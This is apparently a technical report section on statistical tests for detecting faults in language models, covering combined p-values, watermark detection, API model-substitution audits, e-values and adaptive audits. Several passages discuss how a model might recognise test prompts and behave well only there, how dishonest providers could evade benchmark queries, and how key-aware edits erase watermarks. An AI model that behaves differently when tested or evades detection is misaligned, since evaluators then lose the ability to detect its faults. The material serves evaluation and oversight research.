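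Splicing checks the statistics but shows little about how a real fault would spread across the suite. To learn that, the developer has to train or instruct a model to misbehave, which can change more of its behaviour than intended. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on computer code and found that its continuations of Wikipedia passages also changed detectably. The evaluator therefore needs a large separate sample from the faulty model to measure how many probes the fault affects.

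Checking that a test detects an obvious fault is a useful first step. Yang and colleagues swapped the gender in patient descriptions and asked two Llama models whether the patient was male. The answer flipped 87% of the time for the smaller model and 96% for the larger, and their tests detected the effect easily. When they instead raised the patient's age by one year, four of their five measures correctly showed no significant effect for the smaller model, and the fifth was just significant (p = 0.046). Such controls can reveal a broken pipeline, but they don't show how small a fault the tests can detect.

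Chauvin and colleagues made 58 altered versions of each of five models, 290 in all. They fine-tuned some for 1 to 512 steps, removed about 0.1% to 100% of the weights from others, and added noise of different sizes to the rest. Grading the faults this way let them find the smallest change that each detection method caught reliably.

When testing classifiers that read internal activations, the planted examples of deception should come from a different source than the classifiers' training data. If both came from instructing a model to lie, a classifier might respond to the instruction and miss lies told without one, and the test would overstate how well it detects deception. A model fine-tuned to conceal unfinished work could supply the planted examples instead. None of the studies described here combined activation classifiers, so their results don't show how well AF would work on them.

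### Fisher's method on changed language models

*You've Changed*, by Dima and colleagues, is the closest published test of combined p-values on language models. They used five OpenAI models, ranging from text-ada-001, which has about 350 million parameters, to text-davinci-003 and its replacement, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. Each model generated 22,000 reviews, news stories and tweets.

The features included sentiment, lexical diversity (the variety of words in a text), word count, reading ease and perplexity, which measures how poorly an older model, GPT-2, predicts the text. For each feature, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compared two batches of texts by finding the largest gap between the shares that score at or below the same value. On perplexity, the gap between text-davinci-003 and its replacement was 0.365, far more than chance would produce with 22,000 texts from each model.

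The first sanity check compared two halves of each model's text on perplexity. The five p-values ranged from 0.23 to 0.90, so there were no false alarms at the 5% level. But a test with a false-alarm rate of 20% would raise no alarms in five comparisons 33% of the time, and a test with a rate of 45% would still do so 5% of the time. A later chart adds 55 same-model tests on other features, and Dima and colleagues say these avoided false alarms. That is better evidence, although correctly calibrated tests would average nearly three alarms in 55, and features of the same texts are not independent. All these checks cover single features, so none measures how often the Fisher combination raises a false alarm.

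The later tables show how sensitive the tests are to small changes. Dima and colleagues started with a collection of text-davinci-003 texts, gradually replaced them with gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct texts to make a series of collections, and tested whether neighbouring collections differed. They applied Fisher's method to word count, sentiment and lexical diversity, which they call "arguably independent", and compared it with a Bonferroni rule covering all the available features. The table shows how often each test detected the difference with 11,000 texts per collection.

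| Feature or combination | 10-point difference | 5 points | 4 points | 3 points | 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word count | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97% | 0% |
| Sentiment | 100% | 100% | 64% | 0% | 0% |
| Lexical diversity | 100% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Fisher, these three features | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Bonferroni, all features | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The article reports 84% for sentiment at 4 points in its text but 64% in its table. With 22,000 texts, both combinations always detected 3-point differences but never detected 2-point differences, although word count alone detected 84% of the 2-point differences.

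Fisher and Bonferroni tied at every size. Both did better than most single features, which is useful when you don't know which feature will respond. Word count alone beat them both, however. Combining the p-values also worked better than combining the features. A multivariate Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the same three features found no 5-point differences with 11,000 texts.

The tie is weaker evidence about the two methods than it seems. With steps of one percentage point, the series contains about 100 neighbouring pairs, and no completed test rejected the null on any of them. A valid 5% test on fresh samples would reject about five, even if the collections didn't differ. There were no rejections probably because neighbouring collections overlapped, which cancelled most of the chance variation. The table therefore can't provide a false-alarm rate, and it makes detection look more all-or-nothing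 than it would be with fresh text. By a rough calculation, word count would catch a 3-point difference in about two-thirds of fresh samples of 11,000, rather than 97%.

Overlap also weakens Fisher's method by pushing the p-values of unaffected features towards 1, which weakens the sum just as saturated probes do. The choice of features favoured Fisher's method, since the three were also the most sensitive in the table. They may not be independent, however. Dima and colleagues note that measures of lexical diversity are sensitive to text length, which word count measures. Repeated same-model comparisons of the combined statistic would show whether this matters.

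They also deliberately changed the behaviour of Llama 3 70B by adding a line to its instructions, and collected 3,000 book reviews under each condition. One version of the line called the model the darkest and saddest ever, and the other called it the brightest and happiest. Both began by telling the model to ignore what followed. The reviews looked normal, but the sentiment test separated all three sets. Average sentiment fell from 0.584 without the line to 0.420 with the sad version and 0.480 with the happy one. Because the happy version lowered sentiment, a one-sided probe for excessive cheerfulness would have missed its effect.

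### Sparse signals in watermarked text

Watermark detection is the best available test of sparse signals in AI output. A watermarking model uses secret pseudorandom numbers to help choose each token, which is a word or part of a word. Someone with the secret key can compute a p-value for every token. In ordinary human text, these p-values are uniform and independent. In watermarked text, some are smaller than chance would predict, but human edits erase the signal from the tokens they affect. A 400-token text resembles a suite of 400 probes in which an unknown share carry a signal.

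Fisher's method, a common watermark detection rule, adds −ln p over all tokens. Li, Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Detection of Watermarks for Large Language Models Under Human Edits*, compared this rule and other sums with a truncated goodness-of-fit test. Their test generalises higher criticism and ignores cutoffs in the extreme tail.

On 5,000 texts without a watermark, all the tests had false-alarm rates between 0.6% and 1.4%, against a nominal rate of 1%. Li and colleagues then generated 400-token texts with the model OPT-1.3B at a temperature of 0.1, where the model nearly always picks its most likely token and few tokens carry much signal. The sums missed about 60% of the watermarks, and the best truncated test missed about 30%. At a temperature of 0.7, where the signal is stronger, the tests performed about equally well, and the Fisher-type sum did slightly better under random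 edits.

Their theory supports the same conclusion. Suppose that, as the number of tokens n grows, a share n^(−a) of them still carry the watermark, and the model chooses a token other than its top one with probability n^(−b). The truncated test succeeds when 2a + b is below 1, while the usual sums succeed only when a + b is below 1/2. With a = 0.2 and b = 0.5, for example, the truncated test succeeds once n is large enough, and the sums fail. For 400 tokens, those values mean that 30% of the tokens keep the watermark and the model gives its top token a probability of about 95% at each step.

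This supports adaptive combination, but the truncated test isn't adaptive Fisher, and like truncated higher criticism, it is weak at detecting a single severe fault. Watermark p-values are also uniform and independent by design, while p-values from safety probes rarely are.

He and colleagues found a similar advantage with three models and three watermarks. For one watermark, at a temperature of 0.3 and with 400 tokens, the best sum missed 15.1% of the watermarked texts, while a simple chi-squared test missed 2.9%. No test was best in every setting. Part of the gain came from repetition. Models repeat themselves at low temperatures, and the repeated passages produce clumps of repeated p-values, which the goodness-of-fit tests detect. Removing the repeats made those tests slightly less powerful.

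Repetitive text with no watermark might set off the same tests. The false-alarm check used human writing, which repeats less, so it couldn't reveal this problem. For its own false-alarm check, a safety suite needs runs from the same model that are as repetitive as the responses it will test.

### Changed models behind an API

Several studies have tested whether a company is serving the model it advertises through its API. Gao and colleagues took two samples of responses and compared how similar responses were within each sample with how similar they were across the two. They checked the test on models they had changed themselves, by compressing the weights or adding a watermark. With 25 prompts and an average of ten responses per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% at the 5% level. It had much less power against a version that stored its weights as 16-bit numbers, a mild form of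 compression. Each power estimate came from 100 simulated tests, so it could be off by up to ten points.

The test detected fine-tuning more than half the time after one pass through 1,000 examples. In a harder version of the task that compared characters instead of tokens, it always detected when one model was substituted for another, except within the Llama family, where its power was about 75%. Safety evaluators usually compare closely related models, so the 75% figure is more relevant to them.

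Chauvin and colleagues compared the response-similarity test with two others on their 290 graded variants. They measured how often comparing a model with a changed version gave a higher score than comparing the model with itself. Guessing would give 50%. The response-similarity test reached 67.0%, compared with 87.8% for a small mathematics benchmark and 91.5% for their own test of next-token probabilities. A test that detects one set of planted changes well can do much worse on subtler ones.

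Alarms on live services can't replace tests with planted changes, because outsiders rarely learn what caused an alarm. Gao and colleagues flagged 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models as different from the published weights. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and flagged 37 suspected changes. They had no confirmed changes to calibrate against, so they flagged only jumps of at least 12 standard deviations. They asked four providers about earlier alarms, but two didn't reply and two declined to give details.

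The choice of prompts also affects sensitivity. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* uses prompts on which a model's two most likely next tokens are almost tied. At very low temperatures, a tiny change to the model can change its output on these prompts, but barely affects its output when one token is clearly the most likely. Such prompts could make a safety probe more sensitive, but they would also pick up harmless changes, so the evaluator would have to test them on harmless versions of the model.

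### Faults that the suite can't reveal

If a fault affects no probe in the suite, AF raises an alarm only as often as it would for a healthy model, however serious the fault is and however many prompts are used. Planted faults can't rule this out, since the evaluator can plant only faults that someone has thought of. In the API studies, for example, Chauvin and colleagues point out that a provider could shorten a model's answers without affecting the first token, the only one their test examines. The similarity measure that Gao and colleagues used can have the same value for two models whose outputs differ.

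A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Suppose a fault raises misbehaviour from 1% to 3%, but the model recognises half the test prompts and behaves like the old version on those. The measured rate is 2%, and reaching an average z of 4 takes 4,720 prompts per model instead of 1,560. If the model recognises every prompt, no sample is large enough to reveal the fault. Comparing the model with itself doesn't expose the problem, because it behaves equally well both times. Planting a fault that disappears in response to a particular giveaway can show whether the suite contains that giveaway, but the model may rely on a different one.

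*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) warns that a dishonest provider could detect benchmark queries and evade them, or randomly mix the outputs of two models to make the evidence less clear. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes an audit meant to be hard to notice, but its experiments did not include a provider who fully understood the method.

Attempts to evade a test can leave traces in the p-values. He and colleagues simulated an editor who knew the watermark key and overwrote the half of the tokens with the strongest signal. For Google's SynthID watermark, the best sum-based test then missed 94.5% of the texts, while the chi-squared test missed 0.9%. The edits had probably left too few small p-values, which the chi-squared test detects but the sum-based test and one-sided AF don't. An evaluator could therefore check for suspiciously good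 results as well as bad ones, although a real improvement in the model would look the same.

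## Finding the responsible probes and testing repeatedly

When AF rejects the global null, the evaluator can conclude that at least one probe has a real effect, subject to the false-alarm rate. The test doesn't show which probes have an effect, how large it is or whether it matters. A final p-value of 0.001 could come from a new willingness to help with poisons, or from very slightly worse results on each of forty probes. A developer who has to repair the model needs to know which of these happened.

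### The candidate list

Along with its p-value, AF gives a first guess at which probes are responsible. The candidates are the k probes in the most significant partial sum. If that sum is S₅, for example, they are the five probes with the smallest p-values.

For AFp, which scores each sum with an ordinary chi-square distribution, Fang and colleagues prove that the probability of listing exactly the affected tests approaches 1 as the sample sizes grow. The theorem assumes a fixed number of independent tests whose sample sizes all grow in proportion. More data on an affected probe keeps increasing its contribution to the sum. A healthy probe's contribution stays small, while the penalty for an extra term rises with the logarithm of the sum, so AFp eventually leaves the healthy probes out.

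But a logarithm rises slowly, and the theorem is little help with a suite of 100 probes. Suppose the one faulty probe has a z of 4 and the p-values of the 99 healthy probes are spread evenly between 0 and 1. By calculation, AFp's most significant sum then contains about 20 probes, 19 of them healthy. The faulty probe would need a z of about 16, and therefore 16 times as many prompts, to exclude the most extreme healthy probe, which typically has a p-value of 0.007. AF with the scoring of Cai and colleagues does much better and would typically list only the faulty probe. It has more trouble with moderate faults. If 10 of 100 probes shift by 2, the ten smallest p-values come from about six faulty probes and four healthy ones.

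A small change in the p-values can also change the list. *P-value evaluation, variability index and biomarker categorization for adaptively weighted Fisher's meta-analysis* (Huo, Tang and colleagues, 2017) gives an example from the mouse data. One gene measurement had p-values of 0.000391, 0.0962 and 0.00211 in three tissues, and AFp selected all three. Another had 0.000356, 0.1026 and 0.00206, and AFp left out the second tissue. To detect such borderline choices, Huo and colleagues resample the data many times and record whether AFp selects each tissue. Their variability index is four times the variance of that yes-or-no outcome, so it is 0 if the outcome never changes and 1 if AFp selects the tissue half the time. The second tissue scored about 0.93 for both gene measurements, which means AFp selected it in either about 37% or about 63% of the resamples. An evaluator can run the same check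 by resampling whole prompts.

When probes are correlated, healthy ones can end up on the list of those responsible. Suppose 40 healthy classifiers on neighbouring layers have test errors that correlate at 0.9. In one run out of 20, their shared component will exceed 1.645 by chance, which gives a typical classifier a p-value of 0.06 or less. If a real fault has shifted ten other probes by one standard error each, most of the healthy classifiers in such a run will rank ahead of most of the shifted probes.

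Taking the k smallest p-values is the wrong search when probes are correlated, because the null distribution of a sum depends on which probes are in it. Two fairly small p-values from unrelated probes can be stronger evidence than two smaller ones from nearly identical probes. Li, Fang and colleagues (2021), in *Association study between gene expression and multiple phenotypes in omics applications*, therefore search every subset of traits. They recommend using fewer than ten traits to keep the computation manageable, so this search is impractical for a suite of 100 probes.

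Even the full search can miss many affected traits. In one simulation with ten traits, some traits had a much stronger link to a gene than the others. AFp selected 48% of the affected traits at one effect size and 77% at the other. AFz, which standardises each sum, selected only 18% and 20%, because it usually selected only the trait with the strongest link. An evaluator who relied on AFz could conclude that one behaviour was faulty when five were.

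### Confirming the candidates

A probe on the list has a small p-value partly because the evaluator picked it for having one. Suppose a fault shifts a probe by 2 standard errors on average. In the runs where that probe passes the minimum-p threshold of 3.28, its observed z averages 3.75, so the fault looks nearly twice as large as it is. The evaluator needs new data to get an honest estimate:

1. Fix the candidate list and write fresh prompts for each probe on it.
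2. Run both models on the fresh prompts and compute a new p-value for each candidate, corrected for the number of candidates.
3. Estimate the size of each confirmed effect from the fresh responses alone, with a confidence interval, and compare it with the tolerance.
4. Read the transcripts.

Chen and colleagues use a similar procedure for genetic variants, with a method related to AF that drops p-values above a cutoff. They test the whole set, keep the s variants whose p-values pass a screening threshold, and test those again in independent data at level α/s. In their simulations, a version that capped the screening threshold at 0.1 struck a better balance between missed variants and false positives than testing every variant separately.

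The second stage needs far fewer responses than the first. With ten candidate probes, running about 1,130 fresh prompts per probe on each model gives an 80% chance of confirming any given probe whose misbehaviour rate rose from 1% to 3%. That is 11,300 responses per model, compared with 166,000 for the full suite of 100 probes in the earlier example.

Testing each of the s candidates at α/s keeps the chance of naming even one healthy probe at or below α. *Closed testing* gives the same guarantee, usually with more power. To name a probe, the evaluator must reject the global null at level α for every subset of the candidates that includes it. With five candidates, each probe requires 16 tests, all of which AF can perform. The guarantee holds because the healthy candidates form one of the subsets, and naming any of them requires rejecting the null for that subset, which happens with probability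 at most α.

When the list is long, an evaluator may accept a few wrongly reported probes to find more of the responsible ones. The *false discovery rate* is the expected share of reported probes that are wrong. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls this rate for independent tests. It reports the k probes with the smallest p-values, where k is the largest number for which the kth smallest p-value is at most αk/s. Suppose ten candidates have fresh p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.018 and 0.03, with the other five above 0.1. At 5%, Benjamini–Hochberg reports four probes, while testing each at α/s reports two.

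Sometimes no candidate passes. For example, if the alarm came from a decline of half a standard error on every probe, each probe has almost no chance of passing alone. The evaluator should therefore also run AF on the fresh results. A second alarm with no confirmed probe suggests a real decline that is too diffuse to trace to one behaviour.

A probe's confirmed result may still be a side effect of a fault elsewhere. Chen and colleagues restricted their screening simulations to weakly correlated variants because a harmless variant that people tend to inherit with a harmful one is also associated with the disease. Similarly, one lie can raise two of the judge's scores in a probe suite. Fresh prompts will confirm both probes because both scores really changed, and only the transcripts can show that the same lie raised both. Transcript readers should not know which model wrote each response,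 and they should see unflagged responses mixed in with the flagged ones, so that they can also notice if the judge is merely penalising a new style of formatting.

### When language models do the searching

Transcripts often suggest a pattern more specific than the probe's name, such as flattering only users who claim to be experts. Language models can look for such patterns automatically, but many that they report aren't real. The Google DeepMind paper *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how many of the reported patterns were false.

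The researchers gave several automated methods a limited number of queries to a target model. One task was to find dishes for which the model writes longer recipes in French than in English. Another was to find what makes a model answer without hedging, and three more concerned generated images. The researchers checked each reported pattern by trying to reproduce it with 100 new queries. Methods that relied on a language model's own judgement had false discovery rates of about 0.4 to 0.95. Asking the target model about its behaviour was among the worst methods, with a rate of 0.93 on the text tasks. On the recipe task, an adaptive red-teaming method had a rate of 0.83 when a Gemini model ran the search and 0.08 when a Claude model did.

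The repair uses *e-values*, the measures of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 under the null. An e-value works like the winnings from a fair bet that starts with one dollar, so large values count against the null. The chance of ever turning one dollar into 20 is at most 1 in 20, so an e-value of 20 is enough to reject at 5%. Madras and colleagues convert p-values with the formula

E = κp^(κ − 1),

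where κ is a number between 0 and 1 that the analyst fixes beforehand. The average of this expression over a uniform p-value is exactly 1. With κ = 0.5, it simplifies to 0.5/√p.

| p-value | e-value with κ = 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.71 |
| 0.05 | 2.2 |
| 0.01 | 5 |
| 0.000625 | 20 |
| 0.00003 | 91 |

Madras and colleagues used half of each method's queries to search for patterns and the other half to run fresh tests on the patterns found. They then applied eBH, the e-value counterpart of Benjamini–Hochberg, which reports the k patterns with the largest e-values if each is at least K/(αk), where K is the maximum number of patterns and α is the target false discovery rate. With ten patterns and a 10% target, a single discovery needs an e-value of at least 100, while ten discoveries need at least 10 each. Unlike Benjamini–Hochberg, eBH controls the false discovery rate however the tests depend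 on one another, so it is suitable when behaviours overlap.

This brought the false discovery rates down to around the 10% target, but the methods made 36% fewer true discoveries on average with the same number of queries. One likely reason is that eBH requires the analyst to fix K in advance. If K is 50 and the search tests only 20 patterns, every threshold is 2.5 times as high as necessary.

DISCO, the paper's new method, uses the number of patterns it actually tested. This would normally be unsafe, since that number depends on the results. DISCO limits the dependence by giving the searching model only a low, middle or high band for the evidence on each pattern, not the target model's responses. It also stops testing a pattern once its e-value reaches 50 or it has had three rounds of queries. A small correction accounts for the chance that a false pattern reaches 50 by luck. Some runs used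 a variant that shows the searching model everything but has a weaker guarantee.

On the text tasks, DISCO averaged 7.11 verified discoveries per run, compared with 4.39 for a similar search that fixed K in advance. On the image tasks, the figures were 6.92 and 4.11. The estimated false discovery rate was about 1% or lower for both searches. On the hardest task, which involved mirror images, the two were practically tied at about one discovery each.

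A simpler rule that reports any pattern whose e-value reaches 10 did about as well on the text tasks, with 7.86 verified discoveries, but it doesn't guarantee a limit on the false discovery rate. In a synthetic test where real patterns were rare, its false discovery rate exceeded the target. Real patterns seem likely to be rare in a safety search too, so the guarantee is worth having. None of the tasks measured safety. AF tests whether a fixed suite shows any effect, whereas DISCO could then help describe the fault behind a confirmed probe.

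### Testing every checkpoint

A developer who runs AF at 5% on 20 healthy checkpoints has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm if the tests are independent. The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% equally among the planned tests, so each checkpoint is tested at 0.25%. With 100 probes, this raises the z-score that a single faulty probe must reach to trigger the minimum-p test from 3.28 to 4.06.

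Testing the same model repeatedly as data accumulate causes a similar problem. An evaluator might run 100 prompts per probe, see a p-value of 0.08, add another 100 and test again. If the evaluator checks an ordinary two-sided z-test at 5% after each of ten equal batches and stops at the first significant result, the false-alarm rate is about 19%. With unlimited checks, it approaches 100%.

An evaluator who uses e-values can stop testing at any time. If each batch of data is new, the evaluator can multiply the e-values from successive batches, and under the null the chance that the product *ever* reaches 20 is at most 5%. The evaluator can stop once the product reaches 20, or collect more data if the result is unclear.

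This freedom requires stronger evidence in a single test. With κ = 0.5, E reaches 20 only if the p-value is 0.000625 or less, whereas an ordinary test at the 5% level requires only 0.05 or less. An evaluator who will look only once should use the p-value.

E-values lose more power when the signal is sparse. Suppose one of 100 probes has a p-value of 0.00003, which the minimum-p test would turn into a suite-wide p-value of 0.003. With κ = 0.5, that probe has an e-value of about 90. The average of several e-values is also an e-value, even if the probes are correlated. But the other 99 probes contribute about 1 each in expectation, so the average is only about 2, far below 20. Even the best κ for this p-value, about 0.1, chosen with hindsight, gives an e-value of nearly 1,200 and an average of about 13.

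Multiplying the e-values of all 100 probes is valid if the probes are independent, but the product favours dense signals, as Fisher's method does. A null probe typically multiplies the total by about 0.82, so 99 of them would cancel the evidence from the one faulty probe.

Evidence from a second batch helps much more if the evaluator multiplies each probe's e-values across the two batches before averaging over the probes. Suppose the faulty probe again has a p-value of 0.00003. The product of its two e-values is about 8,300, and the average over the suite is about 84, well above 20. Averaging within each batch first and then multiplying gives only about 2 × 2 = 4.

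Another option is to run AF on each batch and convert its final p-value to an e-value. For this fault, AF's p-value would be around 0.01, which gives an e-value of 5 per batch and 25 after two batches. This keeps AF's ability to detect both sparse and dense signals, although nobody appears to have tested this approach on AI models.

### When the evidence can be multiplied

Multiplication is valid if each new p-value is valid given everything the evaluator has already seen. The evaluator may use earlier results to decide which prompts to write next, how many to run or how to weight the probes, as long as those decisions come before the new responses. They can't choose κ after seeing the batch.

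Some batches that look new are not independent of earlier ones. If the evaluator wants to know about prompts in general, new responses to the old prompts repeat any sampling error from the original choice of prompts. Comparing each batch with the same stored responses from the old model also repeats any sampling error in those responses. Madras and colleagues make a related assumption, that each output depends on its own prompt and not on earlier queries. This could fail if the serving system caches answers or the model has memory between sessions.

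Multiplying across checkpoints tests whether *any* of them has had a fault, not whether the latest one does. It is also slow to detect a fault that appears late. With κ = 0.5, 79 healthy checkpoints would typically shrink the product to about one four-millionth before a fault at the 80th could start to increase it.

A developer can avoid this by dividing the initial dollar among possible starting points. With 100 planned checkpoints and a cent on each, the evidence gathered since the 80th has to reach 2,000 instead of 20. That is difficult, but much easier than recovering from a four-millionth of a dollar.

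### Audits that choose their own cases

AF needs a suite of probes, but many audits have no fixed suite. An auditor tries a few cases, notices a weakness and concentrates on it, often with only 10 to 50 cases in total. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, ask what such an audit can establish, and set up two opposed null hypotheses:

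- The *model's null* is that the model meets a target accuracy on every subgroup that makes up at least a given share of inputs, such as 5%. Rejecting it means that the auditor has found evidence of a failing subgroup.
- The *auditor's null* is that the auditor's strategy will settle on a failing subgroup within a set budget of cases. Rejecting it means that the model has passed this particular audit.

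The two can't both be true, so the auditor can test each at 5% without a further correction.

To test the model's null, the auditor multiplies likelihood ratios, which work like the e-values above. Suppose the target accuracy is 85% and the auditor bets that the chosen subgroup's accuracy is 60%. Each wrong answer multiplies the evidence by 0.40/0.15, or 2.7, and each right answer multiplies it by 0.60/0.85, or 0.71. If the subgroup's accuracy is 60%, the evidence typically reaches 20 after about 16 cases. More flexible versions estimate the failure rate from earlier answers and spread the bets over possible starting points, because an auditor may need time to find the weak subgroup.

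The auditor's null takes longer to test. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues prove that no valid test of this null can do better than chance before the budget is used up, because a strategy that has found nothing so far might still succeed on its next case.

The first experiment used GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions, with simulated right and wrong answers. In some versions, the simulated model was weak in chemistry. An auditor who knew the weak area in advance could reject the null hypothesis for the model after 15 to 25 questions. Without that knowledge, auditors who learned from earlier answers found the weakness far more often than those who followed a fixed plan. When the model had no weak area, none of the methods falsely reported one.

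The second experiment audited a real system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human reviewers 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% by category. With a target of 83%, the adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the categories with low agreement, although it wasn't given the category of each case.

In the first experiment, the fixed-plan auditors often passed models that had a real weakness. These passes were statistically correct, because the models did meet the standard those audits tested. Suppose a model is right 30% of the time on 5% of inputs and 95% of the time on the rest. Its overall accuracy is 92%, so an auditor who samples at random will eventually pass it against a target of 85%. Collecting more cases won't change this, because random sampling doesn't concentrate on the weak subgroup.

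Passing an audit supports a claim about the whole model only if the strategy is certain to find a failing subgroup whenever one exists. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues prove that the two nulls then become exact opposites as the budget grows. They suggest combining expert knowledge, which helps when data are scarce, with a learning method that keeps exploring. Even then, the conclusion covers only subgroups of at least the chosen size, so a model that fails on one request in a thousand could pass a perfect audit for subgroups of 5% or more.
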